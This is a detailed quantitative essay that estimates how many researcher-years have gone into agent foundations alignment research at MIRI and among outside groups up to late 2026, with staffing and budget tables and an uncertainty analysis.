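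The high estimate adds Fallenstein, Herreshoff and Benson-Tilsen, theorists at MIRI whose time during these years is harder to trace. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) says the new directions ran alongside many other research programmes, and that most of the work in those programmes was private too, so someone with no papers could have been doing agent foundations full-time. Counting all three in full is probably generous, particularly for Fallenstein, since some of the ideas behind the new directions were hers.

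Neither estimate includes Yudkowsky. When Soares gave up on the new directions in 2020, he wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep "focusing our main efforts there", which suggests that the new directions had been their main focus. The estimates may miss some work by both of them. They published a paper on functional decision theory in October 2017, and Soares solved the original version of the tiling problem while he was mostly working on other things.

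The 2017 shares depend on when people started. If Eisenstat and Herreshoff started in April and Demski and Benson-Tilsen in July, the low group worked 27 months and the high group 54, which is 25% and 50% of the total for a research staff that averaged nine. Over the next three years the team grew, so the same three to six people made up a steadily smaller share of it. As a rough check, MIRI described the new directions as its largest focus over these years. A high estimate of 50% for 2018 is barely consistent with that, so the true figure is probably lower.

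Leaving out the new directions affects the count more than any of these details. Including them would mean counting nearly all of the 57 staff-years from 2017 to 2020, rather than the 11 to 23 in the table. They are left out because MIRI recruited different kinds of people for them and later judged them separately, and because it's hard to credit a field with decades of work that almost nobody in it has been able to read. One argument for including them is that Soares thought anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new directions either.

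### From 2020 to 2026

In December 2019 MIRI still planned to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021. A year later, Soares wrote that the new directions had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the cause was the theory, MIRI's execution of it or the difficulty of the problem. Some staff on the project left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved on to different experiments.

MIRI cut its engineering-heavy work but did not give up on agent foundations. The research it chose to highlight that year included Cartesian frames and Demski's articles. As engineers left, the agent foundations share of the remaining staff probably rose even if nobody new joined, so the table keeps the estimate at three to six people through 2023.

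There is less evidence about the total staff in these years, partly because MIRI sent out no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024. MIRI's team and spending peaked in 2020, and by 2022, after it had scaled back, its spending was the lowest since 2019. McAleese found nine research staff on the website in 2022. The figure of 15 for 2021 is about halfway between that and the 20 for 2020, and the 9 for 2023 repeats the 2022 figure. The researcher-years for 2021 to 2023 don't depend on any of these totals, because they come from the three to six people. They do depend on whether those people stayed and kept working on the same problems. Garrabrant and Demski were still there in 2024, but the high estimate assumes that all six continued.

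MIRI's next change of direction did end the programme. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt AI development. It made communication and policy its main priority. In June, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Yudkowsky and Soares had sponsored the team, but no longer expected this kind of research to produce significant results soon enough. The leadership considered changing the team's focus, or letting it operate under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding, but decided against both.

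Research was also disrupted in the first half of 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that engaging with the decision took up much of his research time, and that applying for grants and looking for jobs later did too. The low estimate for 2024 therefore counts three people at half time for six months, or about 0.8 researcher-years. The high estimate counts all six people for the first half and two for the second, or 4 researcher-years.

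The two are Fallenstein and Eisenstat. In late 2024, MIRI listed Fallenstein among its full-time research staff and described her work on decision theory and logical uncertainty, though that description may have been years old. MIRI's *Team* page in 2026 gives both the job title "Research", whereas most of the other researchers visible there are "Technical Governance Researchers". Eisenstat must either have stayed when the team left or come back later.

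Counts of MIRI's research staff after 2024 can mislead, because its budget classes most of its governance work as research. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), lists six papers, all about governance, and mentions no alignment research.

However, MIRI told donors in December 2025 that it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". In June 2026, *PSA* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026) pointed out how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. When a reader asked why MIRI wasn't on its list, another quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI's communications team, who had said the same day that MIRI still has "a very small alignment research team". Bensinger didn't say how many people are on the team or what they study. The estimate for 2025 and 2026 is therefore zero to two full-time researchers.

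## How much work was done outside MIRI?

People outside MIRI have probably done more agent foundations research than MIRI has, but the evidence for how much they did is much worse. Most were part-timers, students, grant-funded researchers or academics with other job titles, and hardly any published their hours.

The table below covers work up to November 2026. All the ranges are estimates, and several depend on guesses about what share of their time people spent on agent foundations. The scope column gives the narrowest of the three definitions that clearly includes each row's work.

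| Contributors | Years | Scope | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and Demski after MIRI | 2024–2026 | narrow | 2–5 |
| MIRI research associates | 2014–2023 | middle | 3–15 |
| Vanessa Kosoy's group | 2017–2026 | middle | 10–24 |
| John Wentworth and David Lorell | 2020–2026 | middle | 7–12 |
| Dovetail's two leaders | 2022–2026 | middle | 3–6 |
| Orthogonal | 2023–2026 | middle | 1–4 |
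| Other independent researchers | 2019–2026 | middle | 8–32 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2014–2022 | middle | 4–12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2021–2026 | middle | 3–18 |
| Forum authors | 2009–2026 | broad | 6–25 |
| Workshop participants | 2012–2019 | broad | 2–8 |
| Dovetail's fellows | 2024–2026 | broad | 1–6 |
| Other fellows and interns | 2016–2025 | broad | 4–23 |
| University members of the causal incentives group | 2021–2024 | broad | 4–12 |
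| Academics whose results the field used | 2003–2026 | broad | 5–50 |

The narrow and middle rows add up to roughly 40 to 130 researcher-years, compared with 30 to 65 at MIRI. The broad rows add another 20 to 125.

### Converting part-time work

If 30 people each spend a tenth of their time on agent foundations, that is 3 FTEs, or 15 researcher-years over five years. The share of time affects the total as much as the number of people does, and it's much harder to find out. If the share were a twentieth, the total would be only 7.5 researcher-years.

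Hourly pay records avoid this problem, and one small group, Dovetail, has published some from its first fellowship, which began in late 2024. According to Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the four fellows had earned about $24,000 by mid-February at $25 an hour. That's about 960 hours, or 24 40-hour weeks, a little under half a researcher-year. Four people working full-time for the fellowship's three months would have done a full researcher-year. The fellows could choose their own hours, and they worked fewer than Altair had planned for.

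Grants are a worse guide because the cost of a researcher-year varies so much. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research (*May 2021*, 2021). At that rate, the roughly $400,000 that Kosoy's group spent in one year would have paid for nearly seven researchers, but the group had two. The rate can also change quickly within one group. Dovetail offered fellows the equivalent of £36,000 a year in 2025 and £62,400 in 2026, so dividing its 2026 budget by the 2025 rate would overstate that year's work by almost three quarters.

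### Forum authors, workshops and associates

Vanessa Kosoy has belonged to nearly every category of outside contributor. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she describes working in software, mostly on computer vision, before she began doing alignment research in her free time. She read what people at MIRI and on LessWrong were writing, then posted her own ideas there. She was invited to workshops, and eventually MIRI offered to pay her. A later grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let her do the research full-time. Adding up lists of forum authors, workshop guests, associates and grant recipients would count her four times, so the table includes her work from 2017 in her own group's row and leaves her out of the associates.

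Forum authors are the largest and least documented group. Leech's list of people who posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 includes 57 who weren't known to be full-time. If a quarter to a half of them wrote about agent foundations and spent 5–10% of their time on it, they contributed 0.7 to 2.8 FTEs. Those were fairly busy years for the forum, and the table uses half that level as the average from 2009, when LessWrong opened. Strictly applying the OECD's 0.1 FTE check would exclude most of these people and bring the number close to zero.

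Outside guests at workshops contributed an estimated 2 to 8 researcher-years. The low figure is for five guests at 75 days of workshops and the high figure is for ten guests at 150 days, counting 200 working days as a year. MIRI's five workshops in 2013 alone took 50 days, so 75 days is a fairly safe lower estimate, but the number of guests is a guess.

A research associate was closer to a regular worker. Kosoy explained in a disclosure that associates received money from MIRI but weren't employees and had no access to its internal secrets. MIRI had six associates and interns in September 2016. The range in the table assumes that three to five associates besides Kosoy worked 10% to 30% of their time for ten years.

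### Small groups

Kosoy's group, CORAL, has the strongest claim to a long unbroken run of work outside MIRI. McAleese dates the group to 2017. In April 2022, Kosoy's *Hiring a mathematician* announced that ALTER, a new Israeli charity, had a grant to hire one researcher to join her. Her later funding bid, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, raised no money. It listed a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel, and asked for a year's costs for a third member.

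In the low estimate for CORAL, Kosoy works half time until 2022 and full time afterwards, and Appel works half time from 2022. In the high estimate, both work full time from 2017 and a third person joins in mid-2022. The high estimate is probably generous, since the bid suggests the third post was empty at least some of the time. However, Arb's 2025 review put the learning-theoretic agenda at 3 FTEs.

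Wentworth and Lorell's time is easier to count because there are only two of them and they have stuck to one programme. Wentworth was already working on it independently in May 2022 (Filan, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022), and by late 2023 he and Lorell were working together. Their main result that year was natural latents, a version of the theory that still works when its conditions hold only approximately. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), they then spent three or four months trying to make the theory practical, aiming to build a product whose users would show how well the mathematics worked. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth expected them to stay mostly on foundations "until very late in the game".

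Wentworth and Lorell account for about 7 researcher-years, counting Wentworth from May 2022 and Lorell from late 2023 and excluding the months of practical work on a product. If Wentworth began in 2020 and Lorell in 2022, the total is about 12. The months of product work could arguably be counted, since the product was supposed to test the theory, but they would add only about 0.6 researcher-years.

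Dovetail has a small permanent core and a changing set of fellows. Altair wrote in early 2025 of having done three years of research, so that research began around 2022. Alfred Harwood was leading the group with Altair by September 2025. If both worked between half-time and full-time, they have done 3 to 6 researcher-years as leaders.

The fellows have done less work than a headcount suggests. Dovetail (2025) offered places to roughly four to six people for ten weeks, at half to full time, with some extensions to a year. Without extensions, that's 0.4 to 1.2 researcher-years. Dovetail (2026) offered another ten weeks on similar terms, but only to people living in Britain. The money ran out in August, which left no time for long extensions. The high estimate for the fellows is based on the assumption that three people from the 2025 round stayed for a full year.

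Fellows spend part of a fellowship learning the field. Dovetail says that newcomers need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how it relates to the problems, which leaves four weeks of a ten-week fellowship for research. Altair's first-round fellows wrote four explanatory articles and two posts with small original results. Altair attributed the lack of papers partly to the field, where three months is rarely enough to find anything worth publishing, and partly to a lack of skill in running such projects. The table includes learning time because every other row also includes time spent reading papers.

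Orthogonal adds little to either the low or the high estimate. In its founding announcement, it described itself as a European non-profit for agent foundations and hoped to hire more researchers if it could afford them. McAleese found one FTE there in 2025. One person working there from 2023 to now would add just under 4 researcher-years. The low estimate is smaller because much of that time may have gone to running the organisation.

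Work that MIRI's former researchers did after leaving also counts as outside work. In the 29 months since they left, Garrabrant and Demski can have done at most 4.8 researcher-years between them. Half of that is a reasonable lower estimate, given how much time Demski was spending applying for funding.

They have now joined a larger organisation, Resolution. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists five members: Jeremy Gillen, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to hire more researchers and later take interns. Resolution was announced in June 2026 under the name Sequent, so the team can't have existed for more than a few months. The grant described in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* covers the whole organisation, including its computing costs, and $52 million of it depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution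 needs. None of the grant can be converted into agent foundations researcher-years yet.

### Independents and students

Arb's 2025 review names 20 people in and around the field. Twelve of them are in the groups already described or were at MIRI. The other eight include Gillen, who joined Resolution later, and several people who work on corrigibility. If these eight spent between a quarter and all of their time on this research, they contributed 2 to 8 FTEs in 2025. The table uses half that level as the average since 2019, because there were probably fewer of them at first. This is one of the weakest figures in the table, and it has the widest range of any middle-scope row.

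Grant records could narrow the estimate, but they have gaps. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants over the period they cover, and that 52 of the recipients, about one in six, asked not to have a public report. The grants cover many topics, so nobody outside the fund can tell how many of the unreported ones, if any, went to agent foundations researchers.

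Students on short programmes are similar to Dovetail's fellows. Kosoy advertised an agent foundations track in MATS, a research training programme, in October 2023. Altair had led an AI Safety Camp project before starting the fellowship, and MIRI had its nine interns in 2018. Ten to twenty such groups over ten years, each about the size of a Dovetail round, would come to 4 to 23 researcher-years. Altair thinks the programmes that produce papers in three months mostly run experiments, so there may not have been many more pure theory groups than this.

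### Oxford and Google DeepMind

Adding up the people who had ever worked at each institution would count Ryan Carey four times. According to Carey's CV, Carey was an assistant research fellow at MIRI in 2016–2017, an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in the same years, a research fellow at FHI from November 2018 to July 2022, and then an intern at DeepMind. Carey had also been doing a PhD in statistics at Oxford since 2020.

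FHI worked on many subjects, and only a little of its research was agent foundations. Carey led its AI safety group from 2019 to 2022. If the group had four people throughout, as one reader's check of the staff pages suggests, it did about 14 staff-years of work. The estimate counts a quarter to a half of that as agent foundations and adds zero to one person a year for 2014 to 2018, a period for which there is very little evidence.

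One line of its work clearly overlaps with agent foundations. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Carey and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020 to study incentives with causal models, which are diagrams of which things influence which others. The group uses these models to work out what an agent has reason to control or find out. The papers it lists include a causal definition of agency, which researchers can use to test whether a system contains an agent, and a study of human control that covers versions of corrigibility. Both subjects fit the middle scope. The group has also worked on fairness and deception, which mostly don't.

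*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a 2023 tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt, lists 13 members, two at Google DeepMind and eleven at six universities. Subtracting the two at DeepMind from the 4 to 8 full-timers in Arb's 2023 review leaves 2 to 6. The table counts half of their work over four years, under the broad scope because many of them were students.

Work has continued at Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a line of research called Causal Alignment, which tries to establish what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Its researchers proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover the model from the agent's behavior. Dovetail offered its 2025 fellows a project to prove the same result from a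 more plausible set of goals, so people in the field treat it as relevant. Nguyen and Barnett included Google DeepMind's agent foundations work in their short list of research that directly tackles superintelligent alignment.

Shah and Farquhar give no headcount for Causal Alignment and say it includes tests of language models as well as theory. The low estimate is a quarter of the time of the two people on the 2023 list, and the high estimate is three people full-time. The high estimate includes a third person because the paper on defining agency had six authors, and at least one besides those two, Sebastian Farquhar, is now on DeepMind's safety team.

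### Checking against a conference

*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference with room for about 35 people, scheduled for 2–6 March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It was the third in a series. Its topics included decision theory, learning theory, abstractions, causality, logical induction and bounded optimality, which is very close to the middle scope.

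The groups above contain a similar number of people to the conference. There are five at Resolution, up to three in Kosoy's group, two in Wentworth and Lorell, six to eight at Dovetail during a fellowship, one at Orthogonal, two or three at Google DeepMind, and seven other independent researchers. That makes 26 to 29 people, not counting forum authors, other students and academics. If the count had been five or 200, the mismatch with the conference would have been a reason to recheck it.

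Attendance is only a loose check on the number of FTEs. The number of FTEs could be lower, because people can attend without doing the research. When a local student with nothing to contribute asked whether to come, someone on the organisers' side said to apply like everyone else. If 5 of the 35 people worked full-time and the other 30 gave the subject a tenth of their time, the total would be 8 FTEs. The number could also be higher, because Udell and colleagues had limited space and required an application, and full-time researchers who lived far away or disliked conferences would be missing. The 35 places could have been filled from a field of 100 people.

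### Academic decision theory and logic

Academics are the hardest to classify, because agent foundations uses a lot of work that its own researchers didn't do. One of Dovetail's suggested projects is to extend a theorem from an information theory paper by Touchette and Lloyd to several time steps. Another is to explain a 1983 theorem of Brudno's about the complexity of trajectories in dynamical systems. Kosoy's agenda starts from AIXI and reinforcement learning theory. If Dovetail's extension counts as agent foundations, it seems odd to count the few months spent on it but none of the time spent on the theorem it extends.

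Researchers don't divide neatly into academic and non-academic either. Kosoy is also a PhD student at the Technion, an Israeli university, and says that her doctoral research and her research for CORAL "are one and the same". Excluding universities from the count would leave out work that is obviously agent foundations.

One could instead count only research that people did for the sake of alignment, but motives are mixed. Kosoy first became interested out of curiosity, after finding papers on general AI by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter that had nothing to do with risk. Gillen wants the Resolution team to keep some of that curiosity, and says that its questions overlap with ones that philosophers, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have long studied. One of the team's current projects is to find better foundations for game theory, which an economist might do for entirely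 different reasons. Decision theory is especially hard to classify, since a philosopher and an alignment researcher could write nearly the same paper about an agent whose choices somebody else can predict.

Still, the case for the stricter rule is stronger. The total should measure how much effort people have put into solving these problems, and Brudno wasn't trying to solve them. His theorem would exist even if nobody had ever worried about AI. And if we counted results that agent foundations borrowed, a fair comparison with other fields would have to count the mathematics they borrowed too.

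Funding and stated purpose are better tests than motive because they are usually on record. By these tests, all of Kosoy's doctorate belongs in the middle scope, where the table already lists it under CORAL, and Brudno's work doesn't count, however useful his theorem turns out to be.

The estimate for academics under the broad scope is mostly a guess. If agent foundations researchers have made real use of 20 to 100 academic papers written since 2003, when MIRI turned to alignment, and each paper took a quarter to half of a researcher-year, the total is 5 to 50 researcher-years. This excludes Brudno's theorem, which is older. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of such papers. For a reader who counts only work aimed at alignment, this row is zero.

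## What total do these counts give, and how wide is the range?

Under the middle scope, agent foundations had received roughly 115 researcher-years of work up to November 2026. The true figure could plausibly be from 70 to 195. The narrow scope gives about 40 and the broad scope about 165. All three are original estimates calculated from the MIRI table and the table of outside contributors, and nobody seems to have published a cumulative total to compare them with.

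A total of 115 researcher-years works out to an average of about nine full-time researchers over the nearly 13 years since the start of 2014. McAleese counted eight in 2025, so the total is at least the right order of magnitude.

### The formula

The total adds up the work of every group in every year:

$$R=\sum_{t}\sum_{g} N_{g,t}\; r_{g,t}\; s_{g,t}$$

Here $N_{g,t}$ is the average number of people in group $g$ during year $t$, $r_{g,t}$ is the share of a full working year that each spends on research, and $s_{g,t}$ is the share of that research within the scope.

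In the high estimate for 2016, MIRI had 6.5 full-time researchers and 79% of their work was agent foundations, which gives 6.5 × 1 × 0.79 = 5.1 researcher-years. Forum authors contribute only a small part of their time, so the low estimate for them starts from 57 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.7 FTEs.

The MIRI table sets $r$ at 1 for almost everyone except Yudkowsky, which is a bit high. MIRI spent part of 2016 integrating new researchers into the team, according to its *2016 in review* (2017). Senior staff also spent a lot of time that year helping Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, review MIRI's research. MIRI reported in its *2018 in review* (2019) that it put "a large share of our capacity" into recruitment and into getting more people to work on alignment. If the researchers spent 80–90% of their time on research, MIRI's central estimate would fall from 45 researcher-years to between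 36 and 40. The totals omit this correction because there are no records of how the time was divided, but it can only lower them.

### Totals by scope

The narrow total needs one more number, which is how much of MIRI's agent foundations work was on embedded agency, logical uncertainty or decision theory. Two small samples both suggest about 80%:

- MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from 2015–2016 that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about systems that reason about computations like their own.
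- In its review of 2018, MIRI credits 13 results and posts to named members of its own staff under decision theory, world-models and robust delegation. Ten of them come under decision theory or world-models.

One sample favours newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had asked, and the other counts a short post the same as a year's work. The low estimate therefore uses 60%. The high estimate uses 100% because the narrow scope counts people by their main topic, so someone who spends a fifth of their time on tiling agents still counts in full.

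The table shows estimated researcher-years up to November 2026:

| Scope | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.6 × 31 + 2 = 21 | 0.8 × 45 + 3 = 39 | 1.0 × 65 + 5 = 70 |
| Middle | 31 + 41 = 72 | 45 + 71 = 116 | 65 + 128 = 193 |
| Broad | 72 + 22 = 94 | 116 + 51 = 167 | 193 + 124 = 317 |

MIRI contributes 31 researcher-years in the narrow row, 45 in the middle row and 65 in the broad row. In the narrow row, the number after the plus sign is for Garrabrant and Demski's work since they left MIRI. In the middle row, it is for all the narrow and middle work outside MIRI, and in the broad row, it is for the students, forum authors, workshop guests and academics.

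The central figures are geometric means (the square root of low × high), as in Hilton's estimate for the whole field. A geometric mean suits most of the ranges because they reflect doubt about a multiple, such as whether somebody worked a quarter of the time or all of it. For the other independent researchers, whose range is 8 to 32, it gives 16, twice the low figure and half the high one. The central total for work outside MIRI is the sum of the means for each row. The central total for MIRI is instead the mean of its overall low and high totals, because several years have a low estimate of zero, which would make their central estimates zero too.

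Using ordinary midpoints instead would raise the middle total from about 115 to about 130, and the broad total from about 165 to about 205.

The high estimate is about twice the low one for MIRI and about three times the low one for everyone else.

### Checking the staff count against money

MIRI's budgets offer a separate way to estimate how many researchers it had. MIRI reported budgets of $950,000 for 2014, $1.65 million for 2015 and about $1.75 million for 2016, or about $4.35 million in total.

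The cost of a researcher comes from a grant that MIRI didn't get. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. (It gave $500,000 instead because it had strong reservations about the research.) That is $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher, including support staff and other costs. Dividing the three years' budgets by this rate gives

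$$\frac{4.35}{0.375}\approx 12 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{4.35}{0.25}\approx 17$$

researcher-years. The staff count for the same period is 13.3, of which about 9 to 12 were agent foundations. The money covers everyone's research whatever the topic, so 13.3 is the number to compare, and it fits.

The check isn't fully independent, because Open Philanthropy discussed staffing and budget needs with MIRI and may well have got the rate from MIRI. But the staff count is based on the months when people joined, while the other estimate is based on spending, so a large mistake in the staff count, such as missing half the researchers, would probably have shown up as a gap between the two estimates.

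A different estimate of the cost per researcher fits less well. Soares told Open Philanthropy that $3–4 million a year would pay for 9 core researchers, 4 to 8 supporting researchers, and other staff. If the lower budget pays for the smaller team of 13 researchers, that's about $230,000 per researcher per year, which would imply 19 researcher-years for 2014–2016. This is probably too many because MIRI was much smaller then and had to spread its office costs over fewer researchers.

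### Later years

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives MIRI's spending from its tax returns for every year from 2010 to 2024. The table applies the 2016 rate to the years from 2014:

| Year | Spending | Researchers at $250,000–375,000 each | Research staff in the MIRI table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95M | 2.5–3.8 | 2.7 |
| 2015 | $1.65M | 4.4–6.6 | 4.1 |
| 2016 | $1.76M | 4.7–7.1 | 6.5 |
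| 2017 | $2.12M | 5.7–8.5 | 9 |
| 2018 | $3.66M | 9.8–14.6 | 12 |
| 2019 | $6.05M | 16–24 | 16 |
| 2020 | $7.72M | 21–31 | 20 |
| 2021 | $6.81M | 18–27 | 15 (est.) |
| 2022 | $5.33M | 14–21 | 9 |
| 2023 | $6.88M | 18–28 | 9 (est.) |
| 2024 | $6.51M | 17–26 | 5.5 (est.) |

The two methods agree fairly well until 2020. Over those seven years, the money implies 64 to 96 researcher-years and the staff count gives 70. The staff figure for 2017 is slightly too high for the money, possibly because one of the two unidentified people in the end-of-year count wasn't there, or because salaries were low. MIRI (2018) told donors that some staff had asked for fairly low pay to keep costs down, and that it had since given some of them raises.

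After 2020 the methods disagree widely, partly because the staff estimates are probably too low. MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) shows $3.29 million in research salaries that year. Yudkowsky earned $573,000, and the five research fellows ProPublica lists averaged about $207,000. Dividing the remaining salaries by the fellows' average gives about 13 people besides Yudkowsky, for a total of 14 instead of 9. Some of them may not have been researchers, but 9 still looks too low.

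A staff of 14 would lower the agent foundations share for 2023 from 33–67% to about 21–43%, but the estimate of three to six researcher-years would stay the same. The returns on ProPublica also list pay for Benya Fallenstein, one of the theorists in the high estimate, in 2019 and in every year from 2021 to 2024, so she was still working for MIRI. Her pay doesn't show what she was working on.

By 2025 the check is useless for agent foundations. MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025* shows research spending falling from $3.25 million to $1.76 million in a year, while outreach spending rose from $1.76 million to $3.80 million. Total spending was $7.66 million, enough for at least 20 researchers at the 2016 rate, but MIRI had at most about two people working on agent foundations.

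### Why money can mislead

Overheads took up a large share of MIRI's spending when it was small. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows that in 2014 salaries for programme work (research and outreach, as opposed to management and fundraising) made up only 27% of spending, and legal fees another 11%. Civic Intelligence puts programme salaries at 24% in 2015, when conferences cost $310,000 (19%), and at 47% in 2018. A dollar of spending therefore paid for nearly twice as much programme staff in 2018 as in 2015.

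Dividing programme salaries by a typical salary avoids most of this problem. In 2015 Soares earned $66,250 and Yudkowsky $112,040, which are reasonable limits for a MIRI researcher's pay at the time. At those rates, programme salaries of $258,000 in 2014 would pay for 2.3 to 3.9 people, and $404,000 in 2015 would pay for 3.6 to 6.1. The staff counts of 2.7 and 4.1 are towards the lower end of these ranges, as expected, since some of this money went to people who did outreach or ran events.

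The returns also list 8 employees in 2014, 13 in 2015 and 26 in 2018. These figures are two to three times the research staff, so they are far too high to use as counts of researchers.

Some of MIRI's growth in spending had little to do with research. It projected that it would spend $2.8 million in 2018 and, by its own accounts, spent just over $3.75 million. About $300,000 went to securing, renovating and fitting out new offices, and much of the rest of the increase went to recruitment workshops. MIRI also spent about $170,000 on interns, who did at most 1.9 researcher-years of work, so each researcher-year cost at least about $90,000. At the general rate, $170,000 would have paid for about half a researcher-year.

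An estimate based on income instead of spending would include money that MIRI put into reserves. MIRI took in $25.6 million in 2021, mostly in donations, and spent $6.8 million. Its income that year would imply 68 to 102 researchers. Reserves could also affect the 2016 rate of $250,000–375,000 per researcher, since the $1.5 million grant would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap as well as paying for new staff. If MIRI had planned to save some of the money, a researcher cost less than that.

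An average cost also hides big differences in pay between kinds of research. In 2021 MIRI paid the programmer Edward Kmett $600,000 and Fallenstein $144,000. Agent foundations probably cost less per person than engineering, so splitting the budget by topic would give theorists too small a share of the researcher-years.

Pay can rise even when research stops. Garrabrant and Demski left MIRI in mid-2024, so together they did at most one researcher-year there that year. ProPublica lists about $822,000 in pay and other compensation for the two of them, which would convert to 2.2 to 3.3 researcher-years at the 2016 rate. The listing doesn't include a reason for the high total, but severance payments would explain it.

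Unpaid work has the opposite effect. The 2018 return lists Yudkowsky and Soares at 60 hours a week each and Kmett at 40. The OECD's rules cap everyone at one FTE, so the extra hours don't count here, but they would matter for an estimate of hours. MIRI also used donated office space worth $32,530 in 2022 and $224,584 in 2023. The 2022 amount is exactly the difference between its audited spending and the figure on its tax return. The problem is much worse outside MIRI, because people who posted about decision theory in the evenings had no budget.

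The early years show how inaccurate an estimate based on total spending can be. MIRI spent $2.9 million from 2010 to 2012, which would imply 8 to 12 researcher-years, but the MIRI table lists one researcher in each of those years, when most of the money went on other things. Salaries are more informative than total spending. In 2010 MIRI paid its officers $201,200 and paid nothing in other salaries, so it is very unlikely to have had a team of uncounted researchers, unless they were contractors or volunteers. ProPublica's figures start in 2010, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists returns going back to 2000, which could settle whether there were uncounted researchers in the earlier years.

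MIRI spent about $53 million from 2010 to 2024. At the 2016 rate, that would pay for 141 to 212 researcher-years, at least twice the high estimate of MIRI's agent foundations work. Spending is good evidence for the size of the research staff up to 2020, but it can't show what they worked on.

### How the errors combine

Suppose each of the three factors in the formula is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, meaning that the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. If all three were too low by that much, the product would be too low by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. That would be bad luck if the errors are independent. In a product, errors add up on a logarithmic scale, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. So the combined factor is

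$$\exp\left(\sqrt{3\,(\ln 1.5)^2}\right)=1.5^{\sqrt{3}}\approx 2.0$$

An estimate of 16 researcher-years for a group would then mean between 8 and 32, which is the range in the row for other independent researchers.

The errors in $N$ and $r$ probably tend to offset each other, because a looser rule about who counts as a researcher mostly adds people who do very little research. That raises the headcount and lowers the average share of time. If the errors have a correlation of −0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the combined factor falls to about 1.8.

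Adding up many years helps with some errors and not with others. Suppose a field does $\mu$ researcher-years of work each year for $T$ years. Each year's estimate has an error of typical size $\sigma$ that is independent of the other years' errors, and another error of size $b$ that is the same every year. As a fraction of the total, the typical error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{T\sigma^2+T^2b^2}}{T\mu}=\frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}+b^2}$$

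The relative error from $\sigma$, which includes mistakes about sick leave or about whether someone started in March or May, shrinks as more years are added. The relative error from $b$ stays the same because a badly chosen boundary affects every year. If it was wrong to leave out tiling agents in 2015, it was also wrong in 2018, so the total is off by the same percentage as a typical year.

For MIRI, the table lists three to six people each year from 2018 to 2023, or 4.5 ± 1.5, for a total of 27 researcher-years. The biggest uncertainty is whether Fallenstein, Herreshoff and Benson-Tilsen were working on agent foundations, which accounts for the whole yearly range. If they were in 2019, they probably were in 2020 as well, so the yearly errors add up to close to ±9. If the errors were independent, the total would be uncertain by only about ±3.7 (1.5 × √6).

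The range of 70 to 195 for the middle scope assumes that every group is at its low estimate or every group is at its high one, which makes it about 120 researcher-years wide. If the groups' errors were independent, the width would be only about 50, even with MIRI treated as a single group. The right width is presumably somewhere in between. Kosoy's hours in 2018 are unrelated to the number of people at Google DeepMind who study causal models, but anyone who guesses generously about one group's hours is likely to do so for the others, so it's safer to keep the wider range.

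MIRI's spending forecast for 2019 is a good reason to be cautious about assuming independence. In November 2018, MIRI predicted that it would spend $4.4–5.5 million, using a model that gave each major spending category a range and treated the categories as independent. MIRI noted that this was a weakness, and that the model also ignored its tendency to spend more when it raised more. MIRI acknowledged in its next fundraiser that spending would fall outside the range, and it ended up spending $6.05 million. The independence assumption may not have caused the miss, but it can easily make a range too narrow.

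### What moves the total most

When MIRI tested which inputs mattered in that model, nearly all the uncertainty came from the number of researchers it would hire. The total for agent foundations is similar, in that a couple of questions matter far more than the rest:

| Source of uncertainty | Low | High | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (central totals, narrow to broad) | 39 | 167 | 128 |
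| MIRI in 2017–2020 (three theorists, or all research staff) | 11 | 57 | 46 |
| Part-time work outside MIRI (middle scope) | 24 | 77 | 53, or about 30 if independent |
| MIRI before 2014 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 4 |

The choice of scope widens the range far more than any other factor, so a total means very little unless its scope is stated. Moving from the middle scope to the narrow one removes 77 researcher-years from the central estimate, and moving to the broad one adds 51. More data wouldn't help much, because people who agreed on every hour worked could still disagree about which hours to count.

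MIRI's 2017–2020 programme is also partly a question of scope, but it has its own row because it depends on one decision, whether to count the new research directions as agent foundations. Counting them would add about 40 researcher-years to the central estimate for the middle scope, raising it to nearly 160, and would raise the high estimate to about 225.

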